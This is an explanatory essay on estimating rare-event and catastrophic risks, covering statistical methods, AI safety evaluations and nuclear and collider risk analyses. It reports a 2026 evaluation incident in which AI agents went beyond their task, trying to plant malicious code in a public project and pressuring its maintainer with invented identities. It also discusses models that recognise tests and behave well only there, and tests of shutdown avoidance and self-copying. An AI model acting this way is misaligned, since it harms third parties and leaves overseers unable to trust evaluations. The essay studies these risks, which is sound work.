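Some probabilities in a risk model can come from tests instead of expert opinion. If an evaluator runs an AI system 3,000 times and never sees a particular failure, that failure is probably uncommon. But most people would accept the risk of a catastrophe only if its probability were far below 1 in 3,000, and 3,000 runs without a failure are weak evidence that the probability is that low.

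### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

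p ≈ 3/n

When a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is about 1 in 1,000, because a system with a higher rate would have no failures in 3,000 trials less than 5% of the time. The actual rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

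The rule also applies to hours of operation. To show by testing alone that a system meets aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take about 34 years.

In 1993 two pairs of researchers concluded that nobody could demonstrate such reliability for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that direct testing would take far too long, and that predicting reliability from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults did not avoid the problem. Running several separately written programs side by side works only if the programs fail independently. Confirming this at such low failure rates would take a similarly impossible amount of testing,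 and separately written programs had already turned out to fail on some of the same inputs.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a program runs for a year without failing, someone who started with no particular view about its failure rate should give it only about a 50% chance of running another year without failing. They also found that other evidence, such as good development practice, was too weak to support a claim that a program fails only once in a billion hours.

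Prior knowledge can still make a test more informative. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a program has no dangerous fault, and a 10% chance that it has a fault that causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 runs. A faulty program would get through 3,000 runs only 5% of the time, so a clean record lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 0.5%. The same test could not distinguish a failure rate of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, so believing the lower rate afterwards is justified only if there were good reasons to believe it beforehand.

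For a bridge, those reasons might come from physics and the record of similar bridges, and for a short program, from a mathematical proof. Nobody can offer a comparable proof for a large language model, and each new release may behave differently from the one before.

Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run millions of trials quickly, but people also use AI systems on an enormous scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts typical test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions of queries that AI models process every day. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is consistent with three million failures in every billion queries.

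### Making a rare behaviour common

An analyst who cannot wait for a rare event can make it more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that an AI model gives the answer x to some request, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The analyst makes an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and calls its probabilities q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

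P(harm) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The analyst can therefore draw k answers from the altered version and weight each harmful one by p(x)/q(x):

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

For example, suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the altered version gives it half the time. Each occurrence then has a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 answers from the altered version will be harmful, so the estimated probability for the original is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would usually include no harmful ones.

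The altered version has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original also gives a second harmful answer 1 time in 50,000, but the altered version gives it only 1 time in 100,000. The analyst will almost certainly miss this answer in a sample of 500, and the estimate will be too low. If the answer does appear, its weight of 2 will add 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, more than 30 times the true total.

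*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling on five fairly small AI models whose inner workings are public. It began with 313 harmful requests from a standard test set and used no tricks to get around the models' training. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| AI model | Asked once | At least once in 10,000 answers |
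|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when sampled once, but repeated sampling revealed a difference of ten percentage points. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling needed. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

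They checked these estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, excluding requests whose samples contained no harmful answer. The check therefore supports estimates down to roughly 1 in 10,000, but not the much smaller ones they also report, such as 1 in 200 billion for one request to Phi-4. If 10,000 samples contain no harmful answer, the rule of three shows only that the probability of one is likely below 3 in 10,000.

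Angell and colleagues also used another AI model to judge which answers were harmful, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, analysts cannot estimate a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 10,000, however many samples they draw.

### Extrapolating from inside the model

Importance sampling needs examples of the behaviour, and sometimes nobody can find any. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared it with a method that needs no examples. They studied how often a language model, given random text, would choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) to come next, which is a harmless event. Their three models had only one, two or four layers, so they could run each 4.3 billion times on each kind of text and measure the true probabilities fairly accurately. They picked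 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them.

Wu and Hilton's main alternative uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a token. They split the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then paired the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. This turned 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. They estimated the rare token's probability as the share of artificial runs in which the model would choose it. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

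Both methods beat direct sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation from activations. To measure accuracy, Wu and Hilton used a score that depends on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

score = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Unlike Brier scores, these are the same whether the true probability is 1 in a billion or 1 in 100. The measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's results using the true probabilities, which an analyst would not have in practice.

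In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models with a score that allows estimates of zero. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The older activation method tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events. Their new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

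The ranking of the two methods depended on how errors were scored. The new method had smaller errors on all three models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally on a logarithmic scale. The older method did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but should not report its result as a best estimate.

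These experiments show that probabilities of 1 in a billion can be estimated for tiny models and simple events. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) extend related methods to whole passages of text in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimating how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. They chose a model with only about eight million parameters, the numbers set during training, because this kind of analysis takes so much computing. They expect that applying it to the largest commercial models will require experts from several fields.

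### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often AI models answer randomly generated prompts with at least 20,000 tokens. Such answers waste computing power but are otherwise mostly harmless.

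For OLMo-3-7B, the longest tenth of answers had at least 479 tokens. Among prompts that produced answers this long, the longest tenth of answers had at least 992 tokens. Among prompts that produced answers of at least 992 tokens, 38.5% produced answers that reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.39%.

The method needs only a model's answers, so Eshra and colleagues could use it on commercial systems as well as on ten open ones. They estimated a probability of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and about 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning-effort settings. In each of four test cases, the method's average over five runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

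### Predicting the worst of many queries

A developer may care more about the most dangerous query among millions than about the average one. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use a much smaller test to predict how dangerous that query will be. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it has never done so. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

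Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, it shows that the largest values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, after putting the probabilities on a double logarithmic scale. If Q(n) is the probability that only 1 query in n exceeds, this gives a straight line:

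log(−log Q(n)) = c − k × log n

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest results in the test and extend it. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative exponent of ten moves toward zero by the same proportion, which is a quarter in the invented example below.

| Queries | Power of ten | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Obtained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 1 in 100 million | Testing |
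| 1,000 | −6 | 1 in 1 million | Testing |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few highest results in the test. If the power of ten for 100 queries had been −7.5 instead of −8, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 1 in 6,900.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both without safety training. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. They report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by far more. The forecasts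 were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

A system can be unsafe even if every query has only a small chance of producing a harmful answer, because small probabilities add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is an 86% chance that at least one does. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast this kind of combined risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

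Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, whether at least one query would produce useful instructions more than half the time.

The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and varied the background instructions. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had led the model to prefer the bad option. Those are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it can act.

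The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked its forecasts at that scale. In another of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew with the size of the extrapolation.

### When use does not resemble testing

Jones's forecasts are valid only if future queries resemble the test queries. The other estimates also depend on which inputs the analyst chose, and even small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to trick the system. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The 28% is the highest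 of 25 results, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording, but users collectively try far more than 25 wordings.

Angell and colleagues also showed that they could predict the highest risks among 70% of the rewordings from results on the other 30%. But if they divided the rewordings at random, as they appear to have done, nearly every request had versions in both groups, so they were predicting risks for new wordings of the same requests, which is easier than predicting them for new requests.

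An estimate can depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Eshra and colleagues generated random prompts in several ways, each based on a different AI model's representation of words. The probability that Nemotron Nano 9B would give a 20,000-token answer was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare AI models under fixed conditions, and warn against reading them as failure rates in ordinary use.

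One remedy is to test with real queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a test using a random sample of real traffic. The sample gave better estimates than deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of forbidden content, but the paper did not find it better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. Real traffic also helps little with very rare behaviour, because even a large sample may contain no examples.

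If only 1 query in a million produces a harmful answer, such queries will rarely come up in testing or ordinary use, but an adversary can look for one and, having found it, send it as often as they like and share it with others. Wu and Hilton study tiny probabilities partly for this reason. An adversary's chance of success depends on how hard such a query is to find, which may have little to do with how often it comes up in ordinary use.

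Tests can also understate the risk if an AI model recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 99.9% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in only 1 test in 100,000. It will probably get through 3,000 tests without a failure, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound further. A model might also behave worse in tests if it believes its actions there have no real consequences.

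### Precursors and near misses

Even when a disaster has never happened, there may have been near misses. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power, and operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That reactor had been running at nearly full power, and about half of its core melted.

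Precursor analysis estimates how close a near miss came to being an accident. For a nuclear plant, the analyst takes the failures that occurred as given, then uses the plant's event trees and fault trees to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began systematic precursor analysis in 1979. It counts an event as a precursor if the conditional probability of core damage was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

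In the waterworks example, if the agent orders a dangerous dose and the limiter blocks it, the conditional probability of a poisoning is 1.4%. This is the 6.9% chance that the limiter would have been out of action multiplied by the 20% chance that the staff would have been too late. If the dose gets past the limiter and the staff stop it, the conditional probability is 20%, about 14 times as high, although neither event hurts anyone.

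Adding up these figures gives a rough accident frequency, but it can count the same danger twice. If the agent orders 1,000 dangerous doses, the event tree predicts about 14 poisonings. An analyst who assigns 1.4% to each of the 931 blocked doses and 20% to each of the 69 that get through will predict 27, because the 1.4% already includes the chance that the limiter fails.

### Ten runs out of 122

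In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a near miss. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which AI agents with internet access had to solve a cyber-security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

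AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in the same run. The intervals below use Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, except the interval for the five other models, which uses the rule of three.

| AI model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
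| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The overall 8% depends on how many runs each model had. If every run had used Mythos 5, and it had behaved the same way, the overall figure would have been about 21%.

The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used these. AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The 122 runs therefore contain less information than 122 independent trials would, and the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

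Several features of the evaluation made the behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went outside the intended task in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions, and it is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

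The 10 runs are only the ones AISI found. Staff noticed the activity from unusual network traffic, not by watching the agents as they worked. AISI then searched the records of all 122 runs and has begun checking earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

A precursor analysis would start from the attempt to insert malicious code and ask how often a maintainer would have accepted it, how many people would then have installed it, and how much damage it could have done before anyone noticed. A nuclear engineer can look up how often a type of valve fails, but there are no comparable figures for maintainers under pressure from a persistent AI agent. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm in any of the 10 runs. Even if they had been independent, 10 harmless runs would give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance that such a run causes harm. (The rule of three gives 30%, but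 it is less accurate for so few trials.)

The incident is still strong evidence that an AI agent can deceive strangers on the internet without anyone suggesting it. Before the incident, an analyst could have given that step in a pathway a very low probability, but now there are examples of it. AISI also judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier. A more capable agent might be harder to spot.

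### From a behaviour to a catastrophe

These methods estimate how often an AI model outputs a certain word, writes too much, gives a harmful answer or goes beyond its task. Each of these is at most one step in a pathway to catastrophe, so none of the methods estimates the probability of the catastrophe itself.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to close this gap with mathematics. He assumes that some quantity, such as the computing power behind a system, varies at random, and that damage is zero below a critical threshold but can be extreme above it. He argues that the probability of extreme damage is then practically the same as the probability of crossing the threshold.

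This follows if damage becomes unlimited immediately beyond the threshold, but that is an assumption for which Perrier offers no data. In the example he uses, damage instead starts small at the threshold and grows as the quantity moves further past it. Extreme damage would then require going far beyond the threshold, which could be much less likely than just crossing it.

Without such a shortcut, someone has to estimate the remaining steps. Suppose tests show that an AI system does something dangerous in 1 to 2 of every million tasks, and that people give it 100 million tasks a year. The behaviour would then occur 100 to 200 times a year. If experts think each occurrence has between a 1-in-10-million and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes per year is between 0.00001 and 0.02. Measuring the behaviour's frequency perfectly would only narrow that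 2,000-fold range to a 1,000-fold range.

Observing the behaviour itself would narrow the range only slowly. After 1,000 independent occurrences without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the chance of one per occurrence would still be 3 in 1,000, 30 times the experts' most pessimistic figure.

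## The chance that the risk analysis itself is wrong

A calculation that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion relies on many assumptions, and the chance that one of them is wrong is usually far greater than one in a billion. The calculation leaves that chance out. This hardly affects an estimate of 10%, but when the estimate is tiny, the omitted chance can make up nearly all of the risk. Accidents involving nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle give some idea of how large such errors are in practice, because analysts had estimated the chance of an accident beforehand.

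### Why one in a billion can mean one in a million

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start with what a scientific report can tell its readers. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only P(X given A), because no argument can fully allow for its own mistakes. The reader wants P(X), which has two parts:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

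Suppose the report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader thinks there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw. If it does, the reader still thinks the catastrophe is unlikely and gives it a 1-in-1,000 chance. The first part of the formula is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

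Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so a lower estimate in the report would barely reduce it. If the estimate had been one in a trillion, or even zero, the total would still be about one in a million. But if the estimate had been 10%, allowing for the same chance of error would have changed the total by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be an underestimate. Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the rate was about 6 in 100,000, but one analysis estimated it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to honest mistakes. The true rate of serious flaws is higher because many flawed papers are never retracted. However,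 physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and not every flaw affects a paper's conclusion.

### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail at three levels, which Ord and colleagues separate because analysts who consider only "model uncertainty" and "parameter uncertainty" tend to forget the other ways of being wrong. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model applies it to the case, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose:

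P(A) = P(theory) × P(model given theory) × P(calculation)

If the chances of failure are 1%, 2% and 1%, the argument has about a 4% chance of being unsound.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated from the planet's rate of heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which is at least a hundred times too low. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.

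The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant theory, but their model omitted the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Calculations can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know that lives depend on it. About 11% of the statistical results checked in papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues conclude that a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

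An assessment of AI risk could be wrong in its theory, its model and its calculation. The theory might wrongly assume that a system that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. The model might have an OR gate where an AND gate belongs, which could easily happen with the gates Barrett and Baum left undecided. The calculation might be done in a spreadsheet, and auditors find errors in most of the spreadsheets they check.

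### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on two particle colliders. Critics feared that a collider might create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists usually answer that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe, many of them more energetic, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

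One influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk from strange matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The safety argument had a flaw that nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if planets were destroyed all the time, any observers would be on one that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year.

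The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it would create dangerous black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano concluded in their safety analysis that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. That figure may follow from the physics if the physics is right, but accepting it as the overall probability would require near-certainty about every theory, model and line of algebra behind it.

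Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the safety argument would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and wanted more analysis before the collider went ahead.

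### How likely is disaster if the argument fails?

The weakest part of this reasoning is the figure for P(X given not A). The result depends heavily on it, yet Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. The table keeps the report's figure of one in a billion and the 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Overall chance |
|---|---|
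| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the collider argument, for example, the new limit on the risk was lower than the old one. If a safety argument is wrong, a reasonable estimate of the risk is whatever a well-informed person would believe if nobody had made the argument. An argument with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong can then reduce someone's estimate by a factor of about 1,000 at most. A physicist who already thought the danger was one in a million could end up at about one in a billion, while someone who started at 1 in 10 should not go below 1 in 10,000.

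Some tiny probabilities are safe to believe even though the analysis behind them could be wrong. Your chance of winning a lottery might be one in ten million, and the chance that somebody has rigged the draw is surely higher. But there is no reason to think a rigged draw would favour your ticket, so your chance of winning is still about one in ten million. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out.

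AI is more like the colliders than the lottery, because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe. It may be worse than the colliders, because cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years and AI has no comparable track record. A developer might calculate a one-in-a-million chance that a new system escapes control. If there is a 5% chance that the developer's theory of the system is wrong, and a 1% chance of escape in that case, the overall chance is about 1 in 2,000. Refining the one-in-a-million estimate would barely change that figure.

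Ord and colleagues also considered the chance that their own argument was wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and readers should believe the report's estimate of one in a billion, the 10% chance that it is right raises the overall probability to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### Adding independent arguments

A second argument helps if it can be sound when the first one isn't. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. First, according to several different theories, any black hole would evaporate at once. Second, a black hole that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have been trapped inside the Earth and done their damage. Third, a black hole that neither evaporated nor kept its charge would either take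 longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth or be of a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Arguments, like safeguards, protect less if they can fail for the same reason. If the three black-hole arguments all depended on one assumption with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that they all fail would be at least 1 in 1,000. They seem fairly independent, because the third relies on observed stars and the first on theories of evaporation. Two tests of an AI system are much less independent if both assume that the system doesn't know it is being tested.

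Ord and colleagues suggest other ways of finding flaws. Separate teams can repeat a calculation. One group can try to show that the risk is real while another tries to assess it neutrally, and each can criticise the other's work. If a risk model predicts small accidents as well as large ones, analysts can check whether the small ones happen as often as predicted.

### High estimates and the same doubt

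Ord and colleagues say that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate just as it raises an extremely low one. Suppose someone argues that advanced AI is 99.9% certain to cause a catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 50% chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability of catastrophe is 94.9%. The chance of avoiding it rises about fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5.1%.

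Most estimates of AI risk are not so extreme. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the complaint that tiny probabilities could justify banning anything by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". In the middle of the range, doubt about the analysis affects high and low estimates quite differently.

Suppose one argument puts the risk at 0.1%, another puts it at 25%, and each has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the risk is 5% when the first argument fails, the overall figure rises from 0.1% to 0.59%, almost six times as high. If the risk is only 0.1% when the second argument fails, the overall figure falls from 25% to 22.5%. To get from 25% to 0.1%, a reader would have to be at least 99.6% sure that the second argument was wrong. A reader could be that sure, but would need specific objections to the argument, not just general modesty.

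The correction should also be made only once. It applies to calculations, which leave out their own possible errors. A forecaster who gives 0.38% after considering everything, including the chance that their reasoning is mistaken, has in principle already made the correction, though it may be too small.

### The Reactor Safety Study's predictions

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and gave its results a margin of error of a factor of 5 either way. No commercial reactor had melted down by then, so the estimate could not be based on a record of such accidents. Analysts of AI risk face much the same difficulty, with far less information about the parts of the systems they study.

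After years of argument over the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders, to assess it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found the method of fault trees and event trees sound. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study had examined only two reactors in detail before extending its results to about a hundred.

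Their most striking example concerned the rods that shut a reactor down. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000, and the study used two simple models to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. If the rods fail independently, the chance is one in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred affects all the rods, it is one in a million. The study took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion.

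Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". Rods of the same design in the same reactor share causes of failure, so the first model deserved almost no weight. Even if the two models were equally likely to be right, the study should have used their ordinary average, which is about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times its figure. This error came from how the study treated dependence between rod failures. Its estimate for the shutdown system as a whole was wrong by much less. Later data, including a German reactor whose system was found not to work during a test, suggested a failure rate four to five times the study's.

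Other errors made the risk look too high. The study often used the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer, and it gave little credit for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It also "smoothed" its results by adding to each category of accident 10% of the probability of the neighbouring categories. If one category has a probability of 1 in 10 million and its neighbour 1 in 10,000, smoothing makes the first look about a hundred times too likely. The overall effect was not large, but Lewis and colleagues remarked that there would have been an outcry if the same trick had lowered the risk.

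Not everyone accepted the review. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error bars were much too small, but held that the study's results were probably 12 times too high and could be at most 4 times too low. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study's report number, concluded from operating experience that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate. Some of that experience came from US Navy reactors, whose relevance Lewis and colleagues had doubted.

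The reviewers disagreed about whether the study had missed any important kind of accident. None had found a new kind that would double or triple the total risk, but some had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. They reported in September 1978, and a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down the following March.

### What reactors did next

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the predicted rate of core melts at commercial reactors with the actual rate. Those reactors had by then run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate of one per 20,000. Two of the accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction. The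 paper counts Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted there. Counting each reactor separately gives one core melt per 3,000 reactor-years.

Three accidents are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If it were 1 in 20,000, the study's central figure, there would still be a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. That figure is just inside the 95% interval for the true rate, which runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700. The observed rate is also within the study's own margin of error, which went up to 1 in 4,000. And the study examined only American reactors, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet design. On the most favourable reading, the first serious attempt to calculate such a risk was right to within a factor of ten.

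Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to accident pathways that the risk analyses left out. At Three Mile Island, poor control room instruments misled the operators, and the study had left this out of its estimate of the chance that emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, operators did things that no risk analysis of the time covered. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and counting it alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction.

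That last step is shaky because it depends on how we classify one accident. At Fukushima, an earthquake and tsunami disabled several safeguards together, so dependence between failures was at least part of the cause. Lewis and colleagues had been unconvinced by the study's claim that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. If Fukushima also counts as an underestimated risk, then none of the three accidents came from a pathway that the study had assessed properly, and we know very little about how accurate its figures were for the pathways it did assess properly.

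### The Space Shuttle

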